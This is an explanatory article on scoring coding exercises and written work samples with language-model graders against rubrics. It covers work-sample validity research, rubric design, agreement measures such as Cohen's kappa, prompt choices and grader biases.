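# Scoring coding exercises and written work samples against a rubric with AI, and how a human can check the scores

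## Work samples, rubrics and the measures used to judge scores

A work sample is a task taken from a job, or closely resembling part of one, that a person does so that someone can score the result. For example, a would-be programmer might fix a bug, and an applicant for a policy job might draft a memo. The work they hand in is called the submission. The scorer uses a rubric, a written standard that lists the criteria and defines levels of achievement for each. For most of the method's history, people did the scoring. Employers, schools and admissions offices now also use a large language model, called the model grader, to score the submission against the rubric.

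Machine scoring dates back to at least the mid-1960s, when Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, developed an essay-grading program called Project Essay Grade. Practical use followed the spread of microcomputers in the 1990s. In software hiring, *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (2025) lists résumé parsing and job interviews among the current uses of AI, and cites work in which language models gave inaccurate feedback on candidates' performance in technical interviews. That finding concerns feedback rather than rubric scores, but it is reason enough to ask how to check a model's scores.

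### Why employers use work samples

*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) defines a work sample test as one in which the applicant performs actual tasks that are physically or psychologically similar to those of the job. The test must follow standard procedures and use a scoring system that experts in the occupation helped develop. This definition is narrower than everyday usage because it excludes paper tests of job knowledge and questions about what the applicant would do in some situation. Writing a small program counts as a work sample, unlike taking a multiple-choice quiz about Python.

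A work sample tests whether people can do a job by having them do some of it. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), a work sample ought to predict performance well because the test is itself part of the performance the employer wants to predict. Psychologists contrast this with testing for "signs", such as intelligence or conscientiousness, which they believe underlie good work.

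Applicants also tend to view interviews and work samples more favourably than methods less connected to the job. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) that found this among 48,750 people in 86 samples. Romaniuk adds that few researchers have studied how far software interviews follow the principles personnel psychologists recommend, so much of the evidence below comes from other occupations.

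The drawbacks of work samples are mostly financial. *Work Samples and Simulations*, from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring guidance for federal agencies, warns that the tests can be expensive to develop and run, that employers may have to update them as the job changes, and that somebody has to observe the applicants and sometimes rate them. It recommends the method for jobs with a limited number of applicants to test, and only where the employer expects new hires to be competent when they start. Grading with a model is meant to reduce the cost of rating, which is presumably why it appeals to an employer with two thousand submissions and three engineers free to read them.

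How people have scored work samples matters when judging an AI that replaces them. According to the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development, observers usually give subjective ratings of either the candidate's behavior during the task or the end result, though some tasks allow a more objective measure such as typing accuracy. A coding exercise with an attached memo has some parts that need subjective ratings and others that can be measured more objectively.

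### How well work samples predict job performance

Psychologists measure how well a selection method works by correlating people's scores on it with a measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. This correlation, called a validity coefficient, is 0 when the scores have no linear relation to performance and 1 when they predict it perfectly.

Hunter and Hunter (1984) reported the classic validity figure for work samples, .54, in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) repeated it in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, in a widely cited table of 19 selection methods. It was the highest value in the table, slightly ahead of tests of general mental ability and structured interviews, both at .51.

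Roth and colleagues found a mean observed correlation of .26 between work sample scores and job performance, which rose to .33 when they corrected for noise in the performance measure. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and this noise lowers any correlation with their ratings. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. At a reliability of .60, a typical value for supervisors, .26 becomes about .34. With a mixture of supervisors' ratings and more reliable objective measures, it becomes .33.

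Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reworked the whole 1998 table in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). They also give .33, but they reused the 2005 result, so their figure does not independently confirm it.

| Estimate | Validity of work samples | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | .54 | Hunter and Hunter's 1984 figure, resting on a 1974 review |
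| Roth and colleagues, 2005 | .33 (.26 before correction) | 54 studies, screened for flaws |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | .33 | The same 54 studies |

The argument about range restriction for which the 2022 paper is known does not explain the fall in the work-sample estimate. An employer has performance ratings only for the people it hired. If it hired them on their test scores, those scores fall in a narrow range, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that their field had adjusted far too much, because it applied large corrections to studies of existing employees, who had not been hired on the test in question. This accounts for most of the drop in the estimate for cognitive ability, from .51 to .31. But Schmidt and Hunter state in a note to their table that they could not correct the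 work-sample data for range restriction, so that estimate had no correction to remove.

The work-sample figure fell because better data replaced bad data. The .54 comes from a narrative review that Asher and Sciarrino published in 1974, in which Roth and colleagues found several problems. The reviewers had counted job knowledge tests and situational judgement tests as work samples. Some of their studies compared only the top third of people with the bottom third, which inflates a correlation. In others, the person who rated job performance had also run the work sample or knew its scores. Roth and colleagues pooled six correlations contaminated in this last way and got an average of .69, compared with .26 in the uncontaminated studies.

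So .33 deserves more trust than .54, though it has weaknesses. Of the 54 studies, 53 tested people who already had the job, and only one tested actual applicants, who may be more nervous or better rehearsed. The 2022 ranking is also disputed. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call it flawed and misleading because it compares methods whose figures include a correction for range restriction with methods whose figures do not. Two of these critics, Bobko and Roth, wrote the 2005 study that supplied the .33. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of the objections are unrelated to the principle being criticized. The dispute is mainly about whether work samples predict better or worse than other methods, such as interviews. If the critics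 are right about range restriction, .33 is somewhat too low, but nothing in the dispute supports a return to .54.

A correlation of .33 accounts for about 11% of the differences in rated performance, compared with 29% for .54. Work samples still rank near the top. In Sackett, Zhang and colleagues' 2023 follow-up for practitioners, they tie for fourth with assessment centres, behind structured interviews (.42), job knowledge tests (.40) and one kind of biographical questionnaire (.38). The estimated gain from adding a work sample to a test of mental ability has also shrunk, from .12 in Schmidt and Hunter to .06 in Roth and colleagues.

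The vast majority of these scores also came from people. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for a body of validity evidence on newer methods, including essay scoring by language-processing software. An employer that replaces its human assessors with a model grader cannot simply quote the .33. It would first have to show that the model's scores track those the assessors would have given or, better, track performance directly.

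### The parts of a rubric

A rubric consists of criteria and levels. A criterion is one thing that the scorer scores separately, such as whether a program handles bad data. Levels are the defined steps on a criterion, such as met or not met, or 0 to 4 with a description of each. Many rubrics also give each criterion a weight, and some include a reference answer, which is a correct or model solution for the scorer to compare submissions against. Exemplars, which are submissions that show what a given level looks like, also help, and they can be real or written for the purpose.

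An invented example is used throughout. A company asks candidates for a programming job to write a program that merges two customer lists and to explain its design in a one-page memo. The rubric has five criteria whose weights sum to 100, and the company rejects anyone whose weighted total is below the cutoff of 70.

| Criterion | Weight | What the scorer examines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 40 | The merged list, against a reference answer |
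| Malformed input handled | 20 | What the program does with broken rows |
| Readable structure | 15 | The code itself |
| Own tests written | 10 | The candidate's test files |
| Memo gives a reason for one trade-off | 15 | The memo |

Even "correct output", the plainest criterion here, depends on a decision by the company. If the same customer appears on both lists with two different phone numbers, the task or the reference answer has to specify whether the merged list should keep the newer number or both. Otherwise, a candidate who guesses differently will lose points because the company was vague. Once this is specified, anyone can run the program and check its output. "Readable structure" stays arguable however carefully the company words it, because two competent engineers can disagree about the same function. The memo criterion lies somewhere between the two. A company could define "met"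 as "names an alternative that the candidate rejected and gives a reason for rejecting it", and a reader could then look for that sentence. The company would still have to decide whether the reason must be a good one.

With an analytic rubric, the scorer gives one score per criterion, and with a holistic rubric, one overall score. A holistic rubric has a paragraph for each level describing a whole submission, and the scorer picks the one that fits best. In traditional holistic essay scoring, two or more raters do this independently, often with an exemplar for reference, and their scores are combined into the final score.

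Analytic scoring makes the result easier to inspect. If a candidate gets 65, the company can see which points are missing and check the work. Analytic scoring may also make scores more consistent. Romaniuk cites the psychologists Highhouse and Brooks, who hold that employers can reduce noise in selection by breaking a judgement into parts, agreeing on standards beforehand and combining independent evaluations. The first two closely describe an analytic rubric.

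But adding up separate scores can give a misleading total. In the example, full marks for output, malformed input and tests add up to exactly 70, so a candidate can pass with code that nobody else could maintain and a memo that explains nothing. A holistic scorer might well fail that submission. The company may be happy to pass it, but it should have chosen the weights with that result in mind.

### Reliability and validity

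Suppose a candidate scores 72. The company might wonder whether a second scoring of the same files would also come out above 70, which is a matter of reliability: how far scores stay the same when the same work is scored again or by another rater. It might also wonder whether people who score 72 can do the job. That is a matter of validity, meaning how far scores measure what the company uses them for. The classical theory of tests starts from one equation:

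observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a submission would get over a very large number of independent scorings. The error is whatever pushes one particular scoring above or below that average. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up in the same way, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

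Scores can be fairly reliable across an applicant pool while decisions about people near the cutoff are close to chance. Suppose true scores in the pool have a standard deviation of 12 points and scoring errors have one of 6. Reliability is then 144 / (144 + 36), or .80. If the errors follow a normal curve and the cutoff is 70, a candidate whose true score is 72 will be rejected in about 37% of scorings.

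The term "true score" is misleading, because a true score can be wrong. If a grader adds four points every time it scores a long memo, those points are part of the memo's true score and don't count as error. The scores can therefore be very reliable even though they partly measure length.

Reliable scores are not necessarily valid, but unreliable scores limit validity because noise weakens any correlation. The correlation falls in proportion to the square root of the reliability, the same rule Roth and colleagues used to correct for noise in supervisors' ratings. If a change of scorer cut the reliability of a work sample from .80 to .40, an expected correlation of .33 with job performance would fall to about .23.

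### Measures of agreement

The usual way to test a model grader is to have it and a human rater score the same submissions separately, then compare the scores. Agreement between them is a form of reliability, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct, because both may, for example, score long memos too high.

Take 100 yes/no judgements, for instance on whether each of 100 programs handles malformed input.

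| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Human: no | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which the two match: 80 + 5 out of 100, or 85%.

Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the matches that would turn up by chance. The human says yes 90% of the time and the model 85% of the time. If each handed out its answers at random at those rates, both would say yes in .90 × .85 = 76.5% of cases and both would say no in .10 × .15 = 1.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 78%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

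kappa = (.85 − .78) / (1 − .78) = .07 / .22 ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The two figures are so far apart because the human passed 90% of the programs. A grader that ignored the programs and printed "yes" every time would agree with the human in 90% of cases, more than the model's 85%, but its kappa would be exactly 0. The skill is in spotting the failures, and the model does that badly. It caught only 5 of the 10 programs that the human failed, and the human had passed 10 of the 15 that it failed. If a "no" takes 20 points out of 100 from a candidate, those 10 candidates would each lose 20 points for a program the human passed, so kappa matters more to them than the 85% agreement.

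Kappa can also change with the pass rate, even when the graders agree equally often. Suppose about half of the programs in another pool fail. Both graders mark 43 programs yes and 42 no, the human alone marks 8 yes, and the model alone marks 7 yes. Agreement is again 85%, but chance agreement is now 50% and kappa is 0.70. Comparing kappas across pools with different pass rates is risky, and anyone who reports a kappa should print the table of counts beside it. How high kappa must be before an organisation relies on the scores depends on how it uses them.

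Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense for ordered levels. On a scale from 0 to 4, confusing a 3 with a 4 is a smaller mistake than confusing a 0 with a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of four levels counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. With only two levels, it equals Cohen's kappa.

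Quadratic weighted kappa squares the distance between scores, which makes it lenient towards small errors. Suppose a human spreads submissions evenly over levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a model scores each one exactly one level higher. Percent agreement is 0 and Cohen's kappa is about −0.23, but quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71. The high value reflects the model's perfect ranking of the submissions, which is reasonable, but a company with a fixed cutoff also cares where on the scale they land.

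For numerical scores such as the total out of 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It estimates the reliability ratio above, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between submissions rather than from differences between scorers or leftover noise. Researchers have to state which version they used, because the consistency version ignores a constant difference between scorers and the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. Suppose a model gives every submission ten points more than a human does, and submissions differ from one another with a standard deviation of 12. The consistency version gives a perfect 1.0 and the absolute-agreement version about 0.74. With the cutoff at 70, that model would pass everyone the human scored between 60 and 69.

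## How a model turns a submission and a rubric into a score

Scoring a submission with a model takes five steps. Someone writes the rubric. A program then puts the task, the rubric and the submission into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model finds the evidence relevant to each criterion and chooses a level for each, and ordinary arithmetic turns the levels into a total. Only finding the evidence and choosing the levels require a model, and many systems get both in a single reply.

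Each step involves choices that change the score, and researchers have measured the effects of several of these choices. In much of this research, models grade text that other models wrote, because AI developers use rubrics to test their own products. Fewer studies use student work, but grading student work is closer to what an employer does.

### Writing the rubric

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for AI models), calls for clear, independent criteria that each test one thing and that a grader can mark as met or unmet.

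"Malformed input handled", from the example of the two customer lists, fails on clarity. A program that meets a broken row could stop with an error message, skip the row silently, skip it and report it, or try to repair it. If the rubric doesn't specify which of these counts as handling, the company has left the model a decision about what it wants from its programmers, probably without noticing. The model makes that decision separately for each candidate, so it may pass one candidate's silent skip and fail another's.

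Even careful rubric writers produce some criteria that are ambiguous or can't be verified. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected criteria that people had already validated and still discarded about 6% for these reasons. One kind required the "most up-to-date" information but didn't specify a date or source to check it against.

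The company can take the decision back by rewriting the criterion:

The rubric item "The program handles malformed input appropriately" (20 points) is vague. A checkable version splits the points between two results of running the program on the supplied test file, in which rows 4, 9 and 15 are malformed: 10 points if the program finishes and the merged list contains every valid row, and 10 points if the program prints the numbers of the three malformed rows.

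Anyone with the test file can now confirm the result in a minute or two. The result still depends on a judgement the company made, that reporting broken rows is worth as much as not crashing on them and that repairing them earns nothing extra. The company also has to tell candidates about (b).

Rewriting can't fix "readable structure" in the same way. Anyone can check a limit such as "no function exceeds 40 lines", but a candidate can meet it with code nobody else could follow, so the company may prefer to keep the vague wording.

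Models can also write the criteria. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, a model called Sabiá-4 broke each official answer into yes/no criteria. The same model then graded the answers and was also one of the 21 models tested, a circularity the paper acknowledges. Whoever writes the criteria should finalize them before grading starts, because candidates face different standards if a model reinterprets the rubric for each submission. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a way to keep the criteria constant for student essays. A general rubric is turned into a checklist once, with a rule for what counts as evidence on each item, and every essay is graded against that checklist.

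### Assembling the prompt

*SaaSBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that build business software, includes its grading prompt. The opening message describes the model as an expert evaluator and limits its reply to a score and a brief explanation in a machine-readable format. Next come the rubric for one item and the evidence, such as a code listing or a screenshot of the finished page. For example, the model scores a community forum's homepage from 0 to 6 using a screenshot and the page's source. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, adding the rubric text raised the correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.62.

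The program also needs a rule for when the model's reply is unreadable or the service is down. *SaaSBench* drops the item from both the points earned and the points available. That is reasonable for a benchmark but awkward for an applicant. Someone with 65 of the 85 points on the first four criteria and an unscored memo would get 76 and pass. If the memo were scored, the total would be either 80, a pass, or 65, a rejection.

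Another setting, temperature, controls how randomly the model picks its words. At 0, the same prompt should give nearly the same reply, but some newer models can't be set to 0. *ComplexIF* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 accepts no temperature setting, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at 1.0 in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. An employer that uses such a model should expect some variation between runs.

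The score depends on which model does the grading, even when everything else stays fixed. In *ComplexIF*, three models graded the same saved responses against the same yes/no criteria. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with the open model GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. A company that changes its grading model but keeps its cutoff at 70 therefore makes passing easier or harder.

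### Finding the evidence before scoring

A model can read a submission and return a level straight away, but a reviewer then has to start from scratch to check it. *BLUEX v2* therefore requires every verdict to include a short justification that cites the relevant passage. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026, presented at the AI conference AAAI) splits the work into two calls. In the first, the model extracts the parts of the answer that are relevant to the rubric and enters them in a record with fixed fields. In the second, it receives the record, the original answer and the rubric, and returns a score.

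Their example is a school science question about which plastic stretches most and how to improve the experiment. The full 3 points require a valid conclusion and two improvements. A student concludes that sample B stretched most and suggests two improvements: stating the type of plastic and stating how much weight hangs on each clamp. The record lists a valid conclusion and one improvement, the weight, and the score is 2. Unlike the score alone, the record shows a reader why the student lost the third point, so the reader can argue that naming the plastic should have counted.

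Wang and colleagues compared the method with single-call scoring on 6,656 student answers, using three models on each of four sets of questions. Agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose in nine of the twelve combinations and fell in three. The gains were most consistent for English answers and essays, whose rubrics cover several things. On the essays, kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.58 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.25 to 0.34 for GPT-4o. Two of the three falls came on a biology question whose rubric amounts to counting key points, which leaves little for an extra step to organise. Exact matches can fall even when kappa rises. GPT-4o's exact agreement on the essays fell from 28.0% to 26.9%, although the paper's text reports a rise.

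The extraction can also go wrong. When two people checked 258 of the science answers, they found that the model had correctly judged whether there was a valid conclusion in 90% of them, but had correctly counted the improvements to the design in only 72%. A miscount can carry over into the score unless the model corrects it in the second call, which still includes the original answer. The three models Wang and colleagues tested are also dated, and none of them reasons at length before answering, so the gain in accuracy may be smaller with current models. The record would still make a score easier to inspect.

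### Two levels or three

Partial credit seems fairer than a plain yes or no, but it is harder to judge. To measure how well models assign it, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 303 AI-written research reports. The models marked each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). Nine human experts graded the same reports.

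Their measure of agreement is macro F1. Take one level, such as "satisfied". Precision is the share of the model's "satisfied" verdicts that the human also gave, and recall is the share of the human's "satisfied" verdicts that the model also gave. F1 combines them so that a low value of either pulls the result down:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. For the 100 programs in the earlier table, where the model and the human agreed 85% of the time, F1 is 0.91 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no", and macro F1 is 0.66.

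The models' macro F1 against the experts was about 0.53 to 0.57 with three scoring levels and about 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating.

The researchers got the two-level results by taking the three-level verdicts and counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed every disagreement between those two levels. They never asked the models a yes/no question, so the comparison doesn't quite show how well the models would answer one. Chance scores also differ, since a grader who guesses at random among equally common levels gets about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. The figures do suggest that a good part of the disagreement is over whether a criterion is partially satisfied or not satisfied at all.

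Results from student work are similar. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three fast, low-priced models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On yes/no criteria for students' chemistry answers, the models matched the teaching assistants' labels 76% to 79% of the time. On essays by learners of English, where each criterion has several ordered levels, the models chose exactly the level assigned by humans only 14% to 30% of the time. Human raters agreed exactly with one another 51% of the time.

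On six of the seven sets of material with ordered levels, all three models scored the work lower on average than the raters did. The models had the criteria without examples, while the raters had each benchmark's own instructions, and Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unstated rating conventions could produce such a shift. An employer can't assume that a model will always be harsh, because the model grader in *FrontierFinance* overrated AI-written work even with a detailed rubric.

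Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, reached a higher exact accuracy of 51% on the same essays in one set-up. But it doesn't explain its scores or cite evidence, so a reviewer gets no help in checking them.

A company can often use yes/no questions to give partial credit, as in the rewritten criterion for malformed input. A program that finishes but drops the three broken rows without reporting them meets (a) and fails (b), so it earns 10 of the 20 points without anyone having to decide what "partially handled" means.

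### One criterion at a time

A model can judge all the criteria in one call, or the program can send a separate call for each. The model can also give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. Pan, Lin and colleagues tested both choices in *RUBRICEVAL* (2026). Their benchmark has 3,486 items, each with an instruction, a model's response and one criterion that the response may or may not meet. They score graders by balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the grader is right when the criterion is met and how often it is right when the criterion isn't met. A grader that always answers "yes" gets 50%. On a sample of the items, GPT-4.1 scored as follows:

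| | Verdict at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| One criterion per call | 75.5% | 82.2% |

A model writes its reply from left to right. When the score comes before the explanation, as in *SaaSBench*, the written explanation can't have influenced the score.

The table probably overstates the gain, because GPT-4.1 was one of four models whose verdicts helped create the benchmark. An item entered the easier part if the four had disagreed when judging all criteria together but agreed when they judged it separately and gave reasons. Their agreed verdict became the correct answer, so GPT-4.1 was largely repeating its own earlier answers when it judged these items separately with reasons. On the harder items, which the four couldn't settle, it rose only from 50.5% to 63.2% with both changes. Qwen2.5-32B, which wasn't one of the four, rose from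 61.0% to 77.4% on the whole sample, so the gain isn't only an artefact of how the benchmark was built.

The two changes also brought the scores from different models closer together. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B grade the same set of responses, the scores ranged from 55% to 80% with everything in one call and no reasoning, and from 62% to 74% with separate calls and reasoning.

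Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score school essays and chatbot replies, and compared the results with human scores throughout. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order every pair of pieces. Tau is 1 if the graders order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way.

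On the chatbot replies, scoring each criterion in a separate call raised tau from 0.17 to 0.46 for GPT-4o and from 0.17 to 0.45 for Llama. In a single call, the models' answers leaned heavily towards "yes". Of the 13 essay criteria, separate calls did significantly better on 11 for Llama but on only 6 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, the single call did significantly better on 4, and 3 of those were first or second in their list. Huynh and colleagues noticed that criteria at the top of a list tend to do best in a single call, so an employer that scores everything at once might at least put the criteria with the most weight first.

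Breaking up a rubric doesn't always help. On the chatbot replies, GPT-4o's overall scores tracked people's overall scores (0.54) better than its separate yes/no verdicts tracked people's verdicts (0.46). The comparison is loose because the targets differ, but it is a reason not to assume that more criteria mean better agreement.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost by far less, according to Rao and Callison-Burch. The extra expense is easy to justify when a rubric has five criteria and the scores inform a decision about someone's job.

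### Exemplars and examples

A prompt can also include exemplars. Huynh and colleagues added three to their separate essay calls, one strong, one middling and one weak, along with context about the task and how to use the exemplars. GPT-4o's scores then agreed significantly better with the human raters' scores on all 13 criteria, with tau rising by 0.01 to 0.11. Because the exemplars and the context were added together, it's unclear how much each contributed.

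For Llama, the same edits helped significantly on only two criteria and hurt on three, all three in a persuasive essay task. The edits made no significant difference to either model on the chatbot replies, where the exemplars answered other instructions and came with other criteria, which gave the models little to compare. An employer should therefore take its exemplars from the exercise it is scoring and test whether they help with the model it uses.

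More exemplars can help, but their effect also varied by task. The original prompts for overall essay scores had 10 to 18 exemplars. When Huynh and colleagues cut them to three, GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.44 to 0.39 on one essay task, barely changed on another and rose slightly on the third. The exemplars for the first two tasks had included explanations of their scores, which may have helped more than the scores themselves.

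An option that takes less work is to put short examples inside the criterion, as in "cites a relevant study (e.g. …)". Sharma and colleagues found that this raised macro F1 on two-level verdicts by 0.01 to 0.03. They also had a model expand and rephrase criteria written by experts to make them clearer, but macro F1 fell by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56. They attribute the drop to the longer wording, which they say shifted the meaning and emphasis of the originals. A company that asks a model to polish its rubric should read every changed line before using the new version.

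### How often the verdicts are right

Pan and colleagues report that GPT-4o, which many benchmarks then relied on as a grader, had a balanced accuracy of 55.97% on the 1,452 items in the hard subset of their benchmark. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Later models did better, with GPT-5.1 scoring 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

The hard items are ones on which other models had disagreed, so scores on them are weak evidence of how well a model grades ordinary criteria. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy subset. The benchmark's answers came from o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which puts o3's first place in doubt. When people labelled a sample of 160 items from both subsets, they matched those answers 85% of the time. A grader that scores well above 85% may be repeating the benchmark's mistakes.

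Peng and colleagues offer firmer evidence on newer models because people labelled all 2,458 of their items. Each item pairs one criterion with either a research report or the full log of an AI system working on a coding task.

| Balanced accuracy | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 88.1% | 71.6% |

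On clear yes/no criteria, the best models of 2026 are about as accurate as a trained human grader. The small model does fairly well on reports but poorly on the coding logs, which average about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), so a small model that works for memos may not work for long records of code. Peng and colleagues also removed criteria that called for subjective preference, so their result applies to the rewritten criterion for malformed input but may not hold for "readable structure".

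### Adding up

Once each criterion has a level, the total is a weighted sum:

S = sum of weight × (level reached / top level)

Suppose the model finds that the merged list is correct, the code partly handles malformed input, the structure is readable, the candidate included no tests of their own, and the memo includes the reason. The fractions are 1, 0.5, 1, 0 and 1.

| Criterion | Weight | Level reached / top level | Points |
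|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Malformed input handled | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Readable structure | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Own tests written | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Memo gives a reason for one trade-off | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **80** |

The candidate passes by 10 points, but a different verdict on any one of the output, the structure or the memo would bring the total below 70. If the company counted "half handled" as not handled, the total would be exactly 70, which is still a pass.

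*BLUEX v2* gives every criterion the same weight, so an answer that meets two of three criteria gets 2/3 × 10 = 6.67. Sharma and colleagues also allow negative weights, which subtract points for faults such as false statements, and divide the sum by the total of the positive weights. They call their heaviest criteria mandatory, but a report can still make up for missing one by meeting enough optional criteria, because the formula adds everything together.

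Under the stricter rule in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a piece of work passes only if it meets every criterion. The candidate above would fail because their submission has no tests. A company can also combine the two rules, for instance by requiring correct output and adding up the scores on the other criteria.

The rule also determines how much a wrong verdict affects the result. Suppose a grader gets each verdict right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It then gets all five verdicts right for about 77% of submissions. With 26 criteria, roughly the average in Sharma and colleagues' rubrics, that falls to about 26%. If every criterion must pass, a single false "no" rejects a good candidate, and a longer rubric makes such an error more likely. In a weighted total, a mistake changes the score only by the weight of its criterion, which is under 4 points for one of 26 equal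 criteria but 40 for the output criterion in the example.

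## How scoring against a rubric differs from open-ended evaluation

An employer can also ask a model to judge submissions without a rubric, which is called open-ended evaluation. The model either gives one submission an overall rating, such as 7 out of 10, or makes a pairwise choice, picking the better of two submissions. Prompts for both often name qualities to consider, such as accuracy or clarity, but without defined levels or weights, the model still determines how much each one matters.

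Turning pairwise choices into scores takes a further step. A common method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each submission a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = exp(strength of A) / (exp(strength of A) + exp(strength of B))

A program then looks for the strengths that best fit the recorded choices. If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A should win about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to every strength changes none of these probabilities. The method therefore shows who is ahead and by how much, but has no natural pass mark.

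### One submission, scored both ways

The candidate who scored 80 in the previous section handled malformed input only partly and included no tests, but got full marks on everything else. A model asked for an overall rating might return "7 out of 10: a clean, working solution that could be more robust". It might rank this candidate higher than a second one who wrote tests but explained nothing in the memo.

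The company decided before any submission arrived that its rubric would give 10 points for tests and 15 for the memo. When the model gives an overall rating instead, it sets the weights itself, as it does with a vague criterion, and may count tests for one candidate but not for the next.

The rubric score of 80 can be split into five claims, including that the candidate included no tests, which anyone can check by opening the folder. The open-ended score of 7 can't be split this way. The model's comment offers a reason, but no rule connects "could be more robust" to the three missing points, so someone who refutes the comment still doesn't know what the score should be.

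Suppose the model scores a submission 0 for tests because it missed the ones at the bottom of the main program file. A reviewer who finds them can point to the lines, and the company changes the 0 to 10, which brings the total to 90. If she disagrees with the open-ended score of 7, she can say little more than that it feels like an 8. With a pairwise choice, two people may agree on the winner for incompatible reasons and never find out.

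A rubric also makes scores from different days easier to compare. An 80 in March and an 80 in June refer to the same criteria and weights, though the company has to keep the same model and prompt, since *ComplexIF* found that pass rates shift with the grading model. An overall rating also depends on the model, and its standard is unwritten. Pairwise strengths are relative to the pool, so beating most of a weak March intake is little evidence of how a candidate would have done in June, unless the company includes some March submissions in the June comparisons to link the two.

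### Biases towards length, position and the model's own family

Most of the early evidence on model graders comes from pairwise choices between chatbot answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, trace three findings of bias to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues: models favoured answers because of their position, favoured longer answers, and favoured their own. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that later studies found swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict in 25% to 50% of cases.

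Those figures are out of date for the best models. Lukassen and colleagues repeated the tests on two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five from 2026. They counted the verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers, then subtracted the number that changed when they resent the same prompt. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the older models and at most 6 for the newer ones.

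Some models still show position bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models in spring 2026 and showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased grader would favour each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. The last two also had a test-retest reliability above .95, so an employer who checked only whether they repeated their verdicts would have missed the bias.

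The direction of length bias now varies by model. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whereas all five 2026 models penalized them, often enough to favor the worse answer when the better one was padded. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and two other models preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed little preference. All of them usually preferred a complete answer to one cut short, as they should. An employer would have to test its own model to know whether it favors or penalizes wordy memos.

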